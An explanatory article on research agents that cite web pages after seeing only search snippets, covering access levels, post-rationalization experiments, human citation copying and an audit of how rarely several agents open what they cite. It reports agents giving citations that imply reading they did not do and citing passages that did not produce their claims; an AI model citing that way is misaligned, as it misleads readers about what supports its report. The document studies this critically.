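# Citing sources from search snippets without reading the full pages

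## What a research agent sees of a page before citing it

A research agent is a language model that searches the web in several steps and writes an answer or report with citations. Several AI companies sell such agents under names like "deep research", and academic groups have built open versions whose tools and prompts anyone can inspect. These agents link each claim to a page but have often received very little of its text, even though their reports look like the work of someone who read the documents. An agent's search tool works much like an ordinary search engine, returning a list of pages with a title, an address and a short piece of text, the snippet, for each. The agent can then open the page or cite it based on those few lines alone.

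The finished report looks the same whether the agent opened a cited page or saw only its search snippet. Finding out which happened requires the tool log, which records the agent's searches, the pages it opened, and what each returned.

### From question to citation

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a question and a description of the tools it may call. It writes some reasoning and then a structured request that names a tool and gives the inputs. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request. During the run, information about a page reaches the model only through the context, so whatever the model writes about that page comes from either the context or its training.

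*DEEPPLANNER* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model has a search tool and a browsing tool. The model sends one or more queries in a search request, and a commercial search service returns a ranked list of ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. To see more of a page, the model has to make a separate request to the browsing tool. Its instructions suggest doing this when a result may be relevant, but don't require it. DeepResearcher, the earlier agent that Fan and colleagues built on, also returns ten results by default. *PatchScout* (2026) tested DeepResearcher for comparison, with a limit of twelve turns of tool use, and found that it stopped before reaching the limit, after only shallow exploration.

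Commercial tools run the same loop. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Web search tool*, describes three steps: the model decides when to search, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results (possibly many times), and the model writes a response with cited sources. OpenAI's equivalent page, *Web search*, lists three actions that a log can contain: searching, opening a page, and searching for words within a page. Because each page opening has its own entry, an outsider with the log can count them.

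### The list of results, and what opening a page adds

*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent with three tools, called search, open and find, and includes some of its logs. In one log, the agent has to find which writer Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, quoted in its Word of the Day for 27 June 2022. The top result of the first search has the title "Word of the Day: Jingoism", the site's name, the right date, and a snippet that defines the word as extreme patriotism and cuts off partway through its origin in the Russo-Turkish War. This result identifies the word, but the displayed snippet doesn't name the writer. The agent then opens the page, which is about twenty lines long, and finds an example sentence with the name Annie Levin beside it.

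Li and colleagues also measured how much the extra tools helped. They gave one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the same hard questions over a fixed collection of documents and changed only the tools. With search alone, it answered 43.9% correctly. Adding the tool that opens pages raised this to 56.4%, and adding the tool that finds exact words within an open page raised it to 62.2%. These figures don't directly measure citation quality, but they suggest that the rest of the page often contained something the model needed beyond the snippet.

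In another of their logs, the question described a musician with some thirty-five albums, one of them named after the area where he grew up. The agent made 64 searches, opened no pages, and answered with the rapper Tyler, The Creator at a stated confidence of 55%, citing a thirty-fifth album that does not exist. The right answer was the Ghanaian highlife musician Gyedu-Blay Ambolley. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's reliance on snippets, which is partly right, but poor queries also contributed. The first of them followed a guess about George Harrison, whom the question does not mention, and opening pages about the wrong musician would have helped only by ruling him out.

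A research agent can cite either a search result or a page it has opened. In *OpenResearcher*, the citation marker gives a display number and a range of lines, and a display can be a list of search results or an opened page. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has the agent wrap each claim in a tag containing snippet ID numbers and forbids it to invent numbers. OpenAI's default is to cite URLs found in the search results. In Anthropic's worked example, the model answers a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon after one search and cites a Wikipedia article, with no separate step to open it. None of the four designs requires the agent to open a page before citing it.

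### Levels of access

The table sorts pages by level of access, meaning how much of a page the agent received. Dividing them only into "opened" and "not opened" is too coarse for most purposes.

| Level of access | What the agent can know | What the agent cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The site, and perhaps a hint of the topic from words in the address | Whether the page loads, and what it contains |
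| Title | The topic, as the publisher of the page put it | The findings, and whether the text bears the title out |
| Snippet | The wording of one short passage | What stands around that passage, such as conditions or a correction |
| Extract or summary | What a second model picked out of the page | What the second model left out or changed in rewording |
| Part of the text | The wording of the part that arrived | Whether the missing part qualifies it |
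| All of the text | The findings together with the limits that the page states | Whether the work behind the page is sound |

The order is rough because a good summary of a whole article can contain a warning that the first half lacks, so an agent at the fourth level may be better informed than one at the fifth. Snippets also vary a good deal in length. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that, in the logs of one OpenAI model, the search tool cut its snippets to a median of 585 characters, which is under a hundred words.

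Some tools fall between the rows of the table. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes one that shows the agent a document's section headings with a 25-token snippet chosen to fit the query (a token is a word or a piece of one). The agent can then fetch a single section. Removing the snippets, so the agent saw only the headings, lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points across three collections of documents when nothing else changed. The search tool in *CORE* (2026) evaluates whole passages for relevance but returns only the most relevant snippet from each, and the agent can ask for more of the surrounding text.

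The fourth row covers more agents than one might expect, because an agent that opens a page often receives only notes or extracts from it. In Fan and colleagues' agent, the browsing tool fetches the first segment of the document, summarises what bears on the query, and decides from that summary whether to go on to the next segment. The main model receives the accumulated notes. QUEST, an open research agent that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, states a goal for each visit. A second model then reads the page and returns a goal-conditioned extract, which consists of selected evidence and a short summary to fit that goal. Singha Roy and colleagues count such a visit as an opened page because their rule accepts retrieval in any form, but they warn that QUEST's many visits do not mean it reads what it cites.

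A log does not always show how much of a page the agent saw. Anthropic's search results contain a title, a URL, the date the page was last updated and a block of encrypted content that only Anthropic's servers can decode. As Singha Roy and colleagues point out, an outsider therefore cannot tell how much text the model got from a search. Newer versions of the tool make this even harder to determine, because the model can write code that filters the results before any of them enter its context. Google's Gemini Deep Research gave Singha Roy and colleagues only the report and its links, with no record of the steps it took.

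### An invented trial, level by level

In an invented study, researchers gave 400 adults with persistent fatigue either a daily iron tablet or a placebo. The journal's page is titled "Daily iron tablets for fatigue: a randomised trial", and its search snippet reads, "After twelve weeks, participants who took iron reported less fatigue than those who took the placebo ..." Below the methods and the main results, one paragraph on the page breaks the result down by patient group. Iron reduced fatigue among the 120 participants who had low iron stores at the start, but the other 280 did no better on iron than on the placebo.

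Suppose a user asks an agent whether iron tablets help against tiredness, and the agent has only a paper's address, taken from a link on another page. The address contains only the journal's name and an article number, so the agent can truthfully write that the link points to an article in that journal, but it can't say anything about iron. If the agent also has the title, it can write, "According to its title, this paper reports a randomised trial of daily iron tablets for fatigue." It still doesn't know the result, so any hint of one would be a guess.

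The snippet contains a result but not how many people took part or who they were. The agent could write, "A search excerpt from a trial of iron tablets reports less fatigue than with a placebo after twelve weeks; I did not open the paper." "Iron tablets relieve fatigue in adults" would claim more than the snippet supports, even though every word of the snippet is accurate.

An extract may or may not fix this, depending on the question the agent passes to the second model. If the question is "Do iron tablets reduce fatigue?", a reasonable extract is "Yes, compared with a placebo, after twelve weeks." The log now records an opened page, but the agent has hardly any more information than before. It can still only make a narrow claim, such as "According to a summary of the paper, patients had less fatigue with iron than with a placebo; the summary gives no results by patient group." If the question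 is "Which patients benefited?", the extract probably contains the paragraph about low iron stores, and the agent can report the limit.

If the tool instead sends the page itself but cuts it off after the methods, the agent learns that the trial enrolled 400 adults and that the researchers measured everyone's iron stores at the start. It could write, "The trial recorded iron stores at the outset, but the text I received ends before the results." This answers less than the snippet did, but it includes a clue the snippet lacked, because researchers who measure iron stores may well have compared patients by how much iron they had stored.

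Only the full text (or an extract that happens to include the right paragraph) supports the sentence the user needs: "In a trial of 400 adults with fatigue, iron tablets helped the 120 who began with low iron stores and did no better than a placebo in the rest."

### Snippet citations and two neighbouring faults

A snippet citation cites a page for which the agent received only the title and the snippet. This includes cases where the agent tried to open the page but got an error message.

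Whether a citation counts as a snippet citation depends on how much of the page the agent saw, not on whether the claim is true. If the agent in the Merriam-Webster run had stopped after its first search and cited the page for the fact that the word of the day was "jingoism", it would have made a correct snippet citation. In the invented trial, the page contains evidence for the claim that participants on iron reported less fatigue, but the claim would still mislead a reader with normal iron stores.

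The definition also doesn't match a count of unopened pages. If a search tool returns long passages, an agent can cite a page it never opened after receiving much of its text. If a second model passes page content to the agent, the agent may receive only two sentences from a page it opened. The open rate, the share of cited links that the agent opened, is therefore an imperfect guide to snippet citations. It is still useful when the differences are as large as in the logs of Singha Roy and colleagues, where it ranges from zero to about three quarters.

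A different fault is to cite an address that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch requested the addresses that ten systems had cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). They call a dead address stale if the archive has a copy, since the page must once have existed, and hallucinated if it has none. By that test, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system. A real page that the archive never captured also counts as hallucinated, so the figure depends on how complete the archive is. The systems are from the generation of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1, and newer ones may differ. A page cited from a search snippet is normally real, so it will pass a check for dead links.

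The reverse fault is to take a fact from a page and cite another page or none. Fan and colleagues' agent does this by design, since it answers with a word, a phrase or a number and gives no sources. When an agent does cite sources, catching this fault requires a list of everything it consulted. According to *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, one developer's test notes, OpenAI's interface can list all the addresses consulted as well as those cited. A page that was consulted but not cited is only grounds for suspicion, because the agent may have rightly discarded it. An agent can also commit both faults in one sentence. If it reads about the iron trial in a news article but cites the journal page, which it saw only in a list of results, it has left the news article uncredited and made a snippet citation.

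Several questions follow from the definition. When an agent links to a page, what may a reader assume the agent has read? How often do agents cite pages they never opened, and how much of that is due to their search tools? When is a snippet enough? What do agents write when a page fails to load? What would make them read a page before citing it?

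## What a citation tells the reader about what was read

At minimum, a reader can take a link in a research report to mean that the linked page exists. Most readers probably also assume that the page supports the sentence, that the sentence came from the page, and that the writer looked at the page. These assumptions are separate, and a working link guarantees none of them.

- The link works, so the address leads to a real page.
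- The page supports the claim, so it contains evidence for it.
- The claim came from the page, and not from the model's training or from some other page. Researchers call this faithfulness.
- The agent opened the page while it was producing the report.

A reader can click a citation's link to see whether it works, and read the page to see whether it supports the claim. To check whether the agent opened the page, the reader needs the tool log, which few readers see. It is harder to check whether the claim came from the page, because even a complete log shows only that the text reached the model, which may still have written the claim from what it learned in training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of the inner workings of one small model, argues that faithfulness can't be observed from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

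In the invented iron trial, only the participants with low iron stores benefited, and the search snippet left that out. Four citations of the trial's page could look like this:

| | The page supports the claim | The page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the page | It reads the whole article and writes that iron helped the participants with low iron stores. | It reads the whole article and writes that iron helped all 400 participants. |
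| The agent did not open the page | It sees the snippet and writes that participants on iron reported less fatigue than those on the placebo. | It sees the snippet and writes that iron relieves fatigue whatever a patient's iron stores. |

The table doesn't show where the claim came from, which can vary within each row. An agent can open the article but then write what its training data contained about iron and tiredness. It can also take a claim from the snippet without opening the article, and that claim still comes from the page because the snippet is an extract of it.

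### Correct citations and faithful ones

Most research on faithfulness concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages and gives them to a model with a question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Researchers usually test these systems by checking whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such support correctness and argue that it isn't enough. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

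Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. A model that already knows this can write the answer, then find and cite a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The citation is correct and looks the same as one from a model that learned the answer from the passage. Their definition of faithfulness also requires the passage to support the claim, but it helps to treat support separately, because a model can take a claim from a page it misread and that doesn't support it.

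To test for post-rationalization, the researchers gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each. The model answered with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, where it had no context, and asked the question again with the altered passage in the set. They counted a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization, because a model that cites passages for their meaning has no reason to cite one for a stray phrase.

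How often the model cited a doctored passage depended on which passage the researchers chose. It cited a random passage with the planted phrase in 12% of cases, a passage it had already cited for something else in 55%, and a passage it had judged relevant but never cited in 57%. The abstract reports the highest figure as "up to 57% of the citations", but it is the rate at which the model cited the planted phrase in one version of the test, not a share of its citations in ordinary use. The percentages also seem to leave out some questions. The 12% is 116 out of 936, although 1,344 questions had a doctored random passage, apparently because the researchers counted only the answers in which the original phrase came up again.

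Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They ran the same passages without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of the plant = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words removed)

If the answer had not cited a passage, the control rate for that passage is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, which they ran without randomness, gives its original answer. When the words were planted in such passages, the model followed them for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Three versions of the model with further training by reinforcement learning did no better. If the answer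 already cited the passage for another sentence, the control rate is 100% when a citation anywhere in the answer counts. This makes the 55% hard to interpret unless Wallat and colleagues matched every citation to the right phrase.

The studies that found 57% and 14% used different models and different citation rules, and Khan and Bhuyan scored every claim, whether or not the phrase came up again. Khan and Bhuyan's model had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so the doctored passage had to replace the original. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could add the doctored passage and keep the original. The difference in citation rules probably explains part of the gap, though neither study tests this.

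It is also unclear what the trap detects. A model instructed to answer from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites the one with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan concede this and have not checked by hand how often it applies. A citation that moves to a doctored passage shows that the model matches citations to words, but not that it wrote the claim from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

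Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the use of memory more directly. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from the model's memory. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate depends heavily on how far off the false date is. For one model it was 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

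Abbas and colleagues also ran automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a claim, and these did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. This was partly because the checkers were weak, since the edited passage contradicted the claim from memory and a careful human would have noticed the wrong date. In ordinary use, however, nobody edits the passages. When the model's memory and the passage agree, comparing the claim with the passage can't show which one the claim came from.

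None of these experiments measures what web agents do. Wallat and colleagues gave their model every passage rather than having it search and open pages, so it had no unopened page to cite. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the 57% as an upper figure for citations in "current attributed RAG systems", but it comes from one model and one set of questions.

Each passage in the experiment was about 100 tokens, roughly the length of a search snippet. A model that took its answer from such a passage and cited it would have cited it faithfully, but would still have seen only an extract of the Wikipedia article. Post-rationalization and snippet citation are therefore different faults, and fixing one in an agent may not fix the other.

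### Does a snippet citation mislead the reader?

The case against snippet citations rests on three premises:

1. By citing a page, a writer presents it as a page that the writer consulted.
2. An agent that makes a snippet citation consulted only a short extract.
3. Readers trust the claim more because of the citation.

If all three hold, readers give the claim more trust than the agent's work has earned.

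Among researchers, a citation implies that the writer consulted the source, whereas a link on a page of search results only shows readers where to find evidence. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, asked researchers in Norway about creating "the impression of having consulted a source by copying others' citations". Of the roughly 7,200 who answered, about 78% called this quite or very problematic. Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, includes "Citing literature without having read it" in a list of 24 questionable research practices. Khan and Bhuyan apply the same convention to AI systems when they call the citation marker "a promise about provenance".

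Ordinary users of research agents may not share the convention, and how they interpret a citation probably depends largely on the wording. If an agent answers a question about Claude Shannon's birth in one line and adds a Wikipedia link, a reader can take the link as a place to check. "The trial found that iron reduces fatigue", with a link to the journal, sounds as if the writer has read the trial. So the objection has some force for the one-line answer but very little for a long research report. An agent can avoid the problem by writing that it saw only a search excerpt.

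An agent that has seen only a search snippet can honestly present only that passage as consulted. Another objection is that the snippet consists of the page's own words, so the agent did consult part of the page, and people cite books after reading a single chapter. But someone who reads one chapter has chosen it and has a fair idea of what the other chapters cover. The search tool selects a snippet, often by matching words in the query, and cuts it off at a length limit. The agent can't tell whether the next paragraph limits or contradicts the finding. In the iron trial, a paragraph outside the snippet limits the benefit to fewer than a third of the participants. The rest of a page will matter this much more often for some kinds of claim than for others, but the agent can't tell from the snippet which kind it has.

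When the page does support the claim, a reader who clicks through and reads all of it loses little, because they do the work the agent skipped. Readers who rely on the citation instead of checking are worse off. They need the agent to work in a way that would have caught a mistake, but an agent that cites from snippets would have cited the page even if the page's next paragraph had contradicted the claim.

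Abbas and colleagues also argue that a passage that agrees with a claim cannot confirm it unless the claim came from that passage. This is too strong for settled facts. An encyclopedia article is good evidence that Berlin is the capital of Germany, however the agent got the answer. But they have a point about disputed questions. An agent that starts with a claim and searches the results for a page that agrees will often find one, even if most of the other pages disagree. The reader then gets a working link to a supporting page and no hint of the pages that disagree.

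The premise with the least evidence is that a citation makes readers trust a claim more. Wallat and colleagues assert this, but their experiment involved no human readers, and they list the effect on users' trust as a subject for further research. The assumption is plausible, since citations would serve little purpose if they never changed anyone's mind about a claim. The size of the effect matters because snippet citations mislead few people if most readers ignore the links, but many if most readers assume that somebody has checked a linked claim.

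### Hard cases

Sometimes the snippet contains the exact sentence that the agent needs. Citing the page is still a snippet citation, but it may do no harm, as with Merriam-Webster's word of the day. But an agent could quote the iron snippet word for word and still mislead, because a sentence that appears on the page can mean something different when read out of context.

Abstracts are harder to classify. If an agent opens a journal's page, finds only the abstract there, and cites the paper, this isn't a snippet citation, because the agent opened the page and received part of the text. An abstract is also better than most snippets, since it is meant to summarise the whole paper. But if the search tool returns the same abstract as its snippet and the agent opens nothing, the definition counts the citation as a snippet citation, even though the agent has the same information. Here the definition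 depends on how the agent got the text, which isn't useful to the reader. In both cases the agent should write "according to the abstract".

News stories often exist in several copies. An agent might read a news agency's report on a newspaper's website and then cite the agency's own page, which it saw only in search results. Anyone who compares the cited addresses with the log will count this as a snippet citation, even though the agent read the whole story. If the two copies match, only the address in the citation is wrong. But the newspaper may have cut the last few paragraphs or missed the agency's later correction. The safe course is to cite the copy the agent read and mention that the story came from the agency.

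An agent may also write a claim from a snippet and open the page afterwards. The log then shows an opened page, even though the claim didn't originally come from it. The important question is whether the agent was prepared to change the claim. Wallat and colleagues suggest a useful test, which is that if someone altered the relevant information in the document, a faithful model would change its statement or turn to other evidence. An agent that checks its draft properly passes because it would have rewritten the sentence if the page had contradicted it, while one that opens the page only to find matching words fails. Both leave much the same log entries, so a reader can tell them apart only when the page does contradict the draft and the reader can see whether the agent changed the sentence.

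### How people cite what they have not read

Researchers also cite work they haven't read. In late 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, tried to estimate how often, using only misprints. They looked at about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people will rarely make the same mistake in a four-digit number by chance, so most of the repeats must come from people who copied the reference from another paper's list.

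The simplest estimate treats the 45 people who first made each misprint as readers and everyone who repeated one as a copier. That gives 45/196, or 23%. It is generous, because someone who copies a reference can also introduce a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new citer finds the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability R the citer goes back to the original, and otherwise the citer copies the reference as it stands. In either case a new misprint may slip in. The fewer citers go back, the more copies each misprint leaves behind. With D distinct misprints, T misprints in total and N citations, the model gives

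R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

For this paper, R is 22%. The formula assumes that the pattern of misprints has stabilized, and dropping that assumption lowers the estimate to 17%. They reported that only about 20% of citers read the original.

*Theory of citing* (2011) extended the method to twelve papers, with estimates between 11% and 58%, and answered several objections. Some authors repeat their own misprints from one paper to the next, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Some misprints are also easier to make than others, but even one with a probability of one in fifty should turn up only about four times among 196 misprints, and the most common turned up 78 times. The citation database had also introduced errors, as 16 of the 88 misprints checked against the original articles were not there.

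Their choice of papers is a bigger limitation. Only very famous papers collect enough misprints for the method to work, and people may read famous papers less carefully because everyone cites them. The preliminary survey results in *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* suggest this, since authors knew less about the famous papers they had cited than about the less famous ones. Simkin and Roychowdhury's own model also gives a higher figure, about a third, for the average citation of papers in one physics journal.

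The main objection is that copying a reference doesn't prove that someone didn't read the paper. A physicist could read a colleague's copy and later take the page numbers from another article. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who looked for the paper with a wrong page number would have noticed the mistake. This is a reasonable argument about habits, not a measurement, and they admit that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved". In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, they conclude only that repeated misprints are "most likely due to copying" from another paper's reference list.

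They also use "reader" loosely, for anyone who at least consulted the original or a trusted database when compiling the references. So the 20% is better understood as an estimate of how many citers took the reference from a reliable source. The share who read the paper could be higher, because some people read it but copy the reference from elsewhere, or lower, because looking up a page number in a database counts as reading.

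Distorted quotations are better evidence of copying than wrong page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case found by Hoerman and Nowicke, in which Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Those six evidently took the quotation from Cole and Cole rather than from Ortega's book.

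In the Norwegian survey, about 20% of respondents admitted that, at least once in the previous three years, they had copied others' citations to give the impression that they had consulted a source. Simkin and Roychowdhury's 20% is a different measure, their estimate of the share of citers who did go back to the original. They estimate that about 70% to 90% of citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. That is a share of citations, while the survey measured the share of researchers who had copied even once. Only 23% of the people Kaiser and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and respondents may not have admitted everything.

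On the talk page for Wikipedia's guideline on citing sources, which editors should generally follow, editors refer to a rule by the shortcut WP:SAYWHEREYOUREADIT (*Citing sources/Archive 38*, 2013). They had argued over what appears to be the same rule in January 2010 (*Citing sources/Archive 29*, 2010). One editor pointed out that no version of it stopped people from citing an experiment they had first heard about elsewhere, as long as they had looked it up. Otherwise, the editor argued, nobody could use a source they had discovered through a Wikipedia article. Someone replied that there had been problems with editors who cited only the experiment without looking it up.

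The same distinction applies to research agents. An agent that finds a page through a search result can cite the page without reservation once it has read it. If it has read only the snippet, it has to name the search result to say where it read the claim. It is easier to check whether agents read the pages they cite than it was to check whether physicists read the papers they cited. Simkin and Roychowdhury had to work from misprints because they had no record of which papers anyone had opened, whereas an agent's tool log records which pages it opened.

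## How often agents open the pages they cite

An auditor measures an agent's open rate, or how often it opens the pages it cites, by comparing the links in its reports with the page openings in its tool log. The auditor first has to decide which addresses lead to the same page and which log entries count as openings. In OpenAI's logs, the choice of entries alone can change the number of openings about fourfold.

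The main evidence is an audit that Singha Roy and colleagues published in October 2026. It covers seven systems, six of which left usable logs.

### The steps of a log audit

The auditor begins with the finished report and lists every link it cites. These links often differ slightly from the addresses in the log, so the next step is to normalise them, which means rewriting them so that different forms of one address become identical. The auditor then goes through the log and lists every page the agent opened. The last step is to count the cited pages that are also on the list of openings and divide by the number of cited pages:

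open rate = cited pages that the agent opened / all cited pages

Suppose an agent's report on iron tablets has six links. Two of them lead to the same journal article, one with a tracking code at the end, so the report cites five pages. According to the log, the agent opened a health agency's page that the report cites, the PDF of the journal article, and a blog post. The blog post doesn't count because the report doesn't cite it, so the agent opened two of the five cited pages, an open rate of 40%. An auditor who skipped the normalising step would match only the health agency's page and get one link in six, or 17%.

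Normalising addresses can also merge pages with different content. Singha Roy and colleagues removed tracking codes and trailing slashes, and they merged the two addresses that each paper has on arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers. One address leads to a page with the abstract and the other to the PDF, so an agent that opened only the abstract and cited the PDF counts as having opened the paper.

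Other researchers use different rules. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, describe a longer procedure that also lowercases the site's name and removes a leading "www." and any pointer to a place within the page. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, strip every parameter from an address, usually the part after a question mark. This removes tracking codes, but on some sites the parameters identify the page, so two different forum threads could be treated as one.

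The auditor must also decide how to add up the links. Singha Roy and colleagues counted each link once per set of questions, so a page that two reports cite appears once in the total, even if the agent opened it for only one of them. They also pooled the links from all reports in a set, so a report with forty citations affects the rate about ten times as much as one with four.

### Seven systems and 125 questions

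Four of the seven systems are general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others are Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. Singha Roy and colleagues used the commercial systems through the companies' APIs, so the results may not hold for the consumer apps. They prompted the models with web search to write a report that grounds every factual claim in the web sources retrieved and cites them, but didn't tell the models to open those sources.

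The questions came from four existing sets. The researchers used all 65 questions in ResearcherBench, which covers current AI research, and the 25 expert-written questions in ScholarQA-CS2. They also used 18 of the 66 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench II and 17 of the 101 tasks in ResearchRubrics, keeping only open-ended questions that require an agent to draw on a body of literature. One question in ScholarQA-CS2, for example, asks for a description of the Sunflower conjecture, progress towards a solution, and related problems. The results therefore describe long reports on broad questions, and agents may behave differently when they look up a single fact.

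What counts as an opening depends on the system. For Luna and Sol, Singha Roy and colleagues counted every page whose text came back under a header that marks it as opened. They found that this text also appears inside the results of other calls, so counting only the log entries for opening a page or finding words within one would have missed about three quarters of the openings. If that proportion held for Luna on ResearcherBench, its count of opened links would have fallen from 95 to about 24, and its open rate from 19% to 5%.

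For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, the researchers counted a link as opened if Anthropic's fetch tool successfully retrieved the page. For DR Tulu they counted calls to its browsing tool, and for QUEST they counted the visits it requested. A failed request could therefore count as an opening for QUEST but not for the Claude models. Even a request that reports success can return no usable content, a problem that *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines.

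The table gives the share of cited links that each system opened, with the numbers of links in brackets.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% (95 of 496) | 13.3% (34 of 256) | 9.3% (27 of 291) | 8.9% (17 of 190) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% (169 of 611) | 30.0% (88 of 293) | 16.1% (68 of 422) | 28.2% (70 of 248) |
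| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 of 1,458) | 3.5% (19 of 536) | 1.1% (8 of 750) | 1.1% (6 of 559) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 of 1,277) | 2.3% (13 of 561) | 1.3% (10 of 751) | 0.2% (1 of 471) |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 of 1,082) | 0% (0 of 445) | 0% (0 of 303) | 0% (0 of 290) |
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 of 294) | 64.9% (63 of 97) | 30.5% (36 of 118) | 29.4% (25 of 85) |
| Gemini Deep Research | no log | no log | no log | no log |

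Luna, Sol, the two Claude models and DR Tulu left most of their cited pages unopened on all four sets, and QUEST did so on two. Across all four sets, Luna opened 14% of its cited links, Sol 25% and QUEST 57%. Sonnet 5 opened 2%, Opus 5.5 opened about 1%, and DR Tulu opened five of 2,120 links.

Luna opened about one in five of the pages it cited across its 65 ResearcherBench reports, but the rate varied widely from report to report. In 45 reports, it opened none of the pages it cited. All 95 opened links belong to the other 20 reports, nearly five to each. If those 20 reports cited about as many pages as the rest, Luna opened more than half of the pages they cite.

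Sonnet 5 opened none of its cited pages in 44 of 65 reports, almost the same number as Luna, but its open rate is about an eighth of Luna's. One reason is that Sonnet 5 cites nearly three times as many pages, and citing more pages without opening more lowers the rate. If it had opened 95 of its cited pages, as Luna did, its rate would still have been only 6.5%.

The rates also vary between question sets. The share of its links that QUEST opened falls from 74% on ResearcherBench to 29% on ResearchRubrics, and Luna's share falls by about half. Both wrote longer reports for DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics than for the other two sets, which may be part of the reason. But Sol also wrote longer reports for ResearchRubrics and opened about the same share of its links there as on ResearcherBench. The smaller sets have only 17 or 18 questions, so a few unusual reports could produce differences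 this large.

Comparisons are most informative between models with the same tools and counting rule. Sol opened a larger share of its cited links than Luna on all four sets, so the search tool can't be the only influence on how often an agent opens pages. Sonnet 5 opened a larger share than Opus 5.5 on three of the four, but both shares are so low that the difference matters little.

### Why an open rate is not a reading rate

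An agent with a low open rate may still have seen much of its sources' text. Luna is the clearest example of an agent that saw little. The researchers conclude from the logs that it worked almost entirely from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters. Luna didn't open 401 of the 496 links it cited on ResearcherBench, and most of those 401 are probably snippet citations.

The auditor can't draw the same conclusion from the logs of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, because the page content in their search results is encrypted. Anthropic says the basic version of the tool puts every search result into the model's context, but a result could contain two sentences or most of an article. Each citation includes up to 150 characters of readable text from the cited content, which gives the auditor some idea of which passage the model relied on, but not of how much of the page it received.

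Some search tools return long passages. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how the way documents are presented affects citations, a GPT-5.4 agent used a search tool that returned five results per call, each with up to 10,000 characters of page text, about seventeen times the length of Luna's median snippet. The agent searched, read the results and cited a median of six documents per answer. Its open rate in a log audit would be zero, although it could have read the full text of a short article in the search results.

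Sonnet 5 may have seen much of the pages it never fetched if Anthropic's search results are that long, but it saw much less of its sources than Luna did if they are as short as Luna's snippets. The log is consistent with both, so the gap between 2% and 19% isn't enough to determine which model read more. DR Tulu's rate has the same weakness, since a count of browsing calls doesn't measure how much text its searches returned. QUEST's rate is more likely to overstate how much it read, because each visit gives the agent only an extract.

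A higher open rate doesn't guarantee a more careful report, either. Singha Roy and colleagues also scored each report for smoothing, which means stating the main conclusions more strongly or broadly than the cited documents warrant. Scores ranged from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On ResearcherBench, QUEST averaged 2.50 and Luna 1.95, even though QUEST's open rate was almost four times as high. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that opening pages is useless. An experiment in the same paper, which gave agents the full documents, is a better test of what reading adds.

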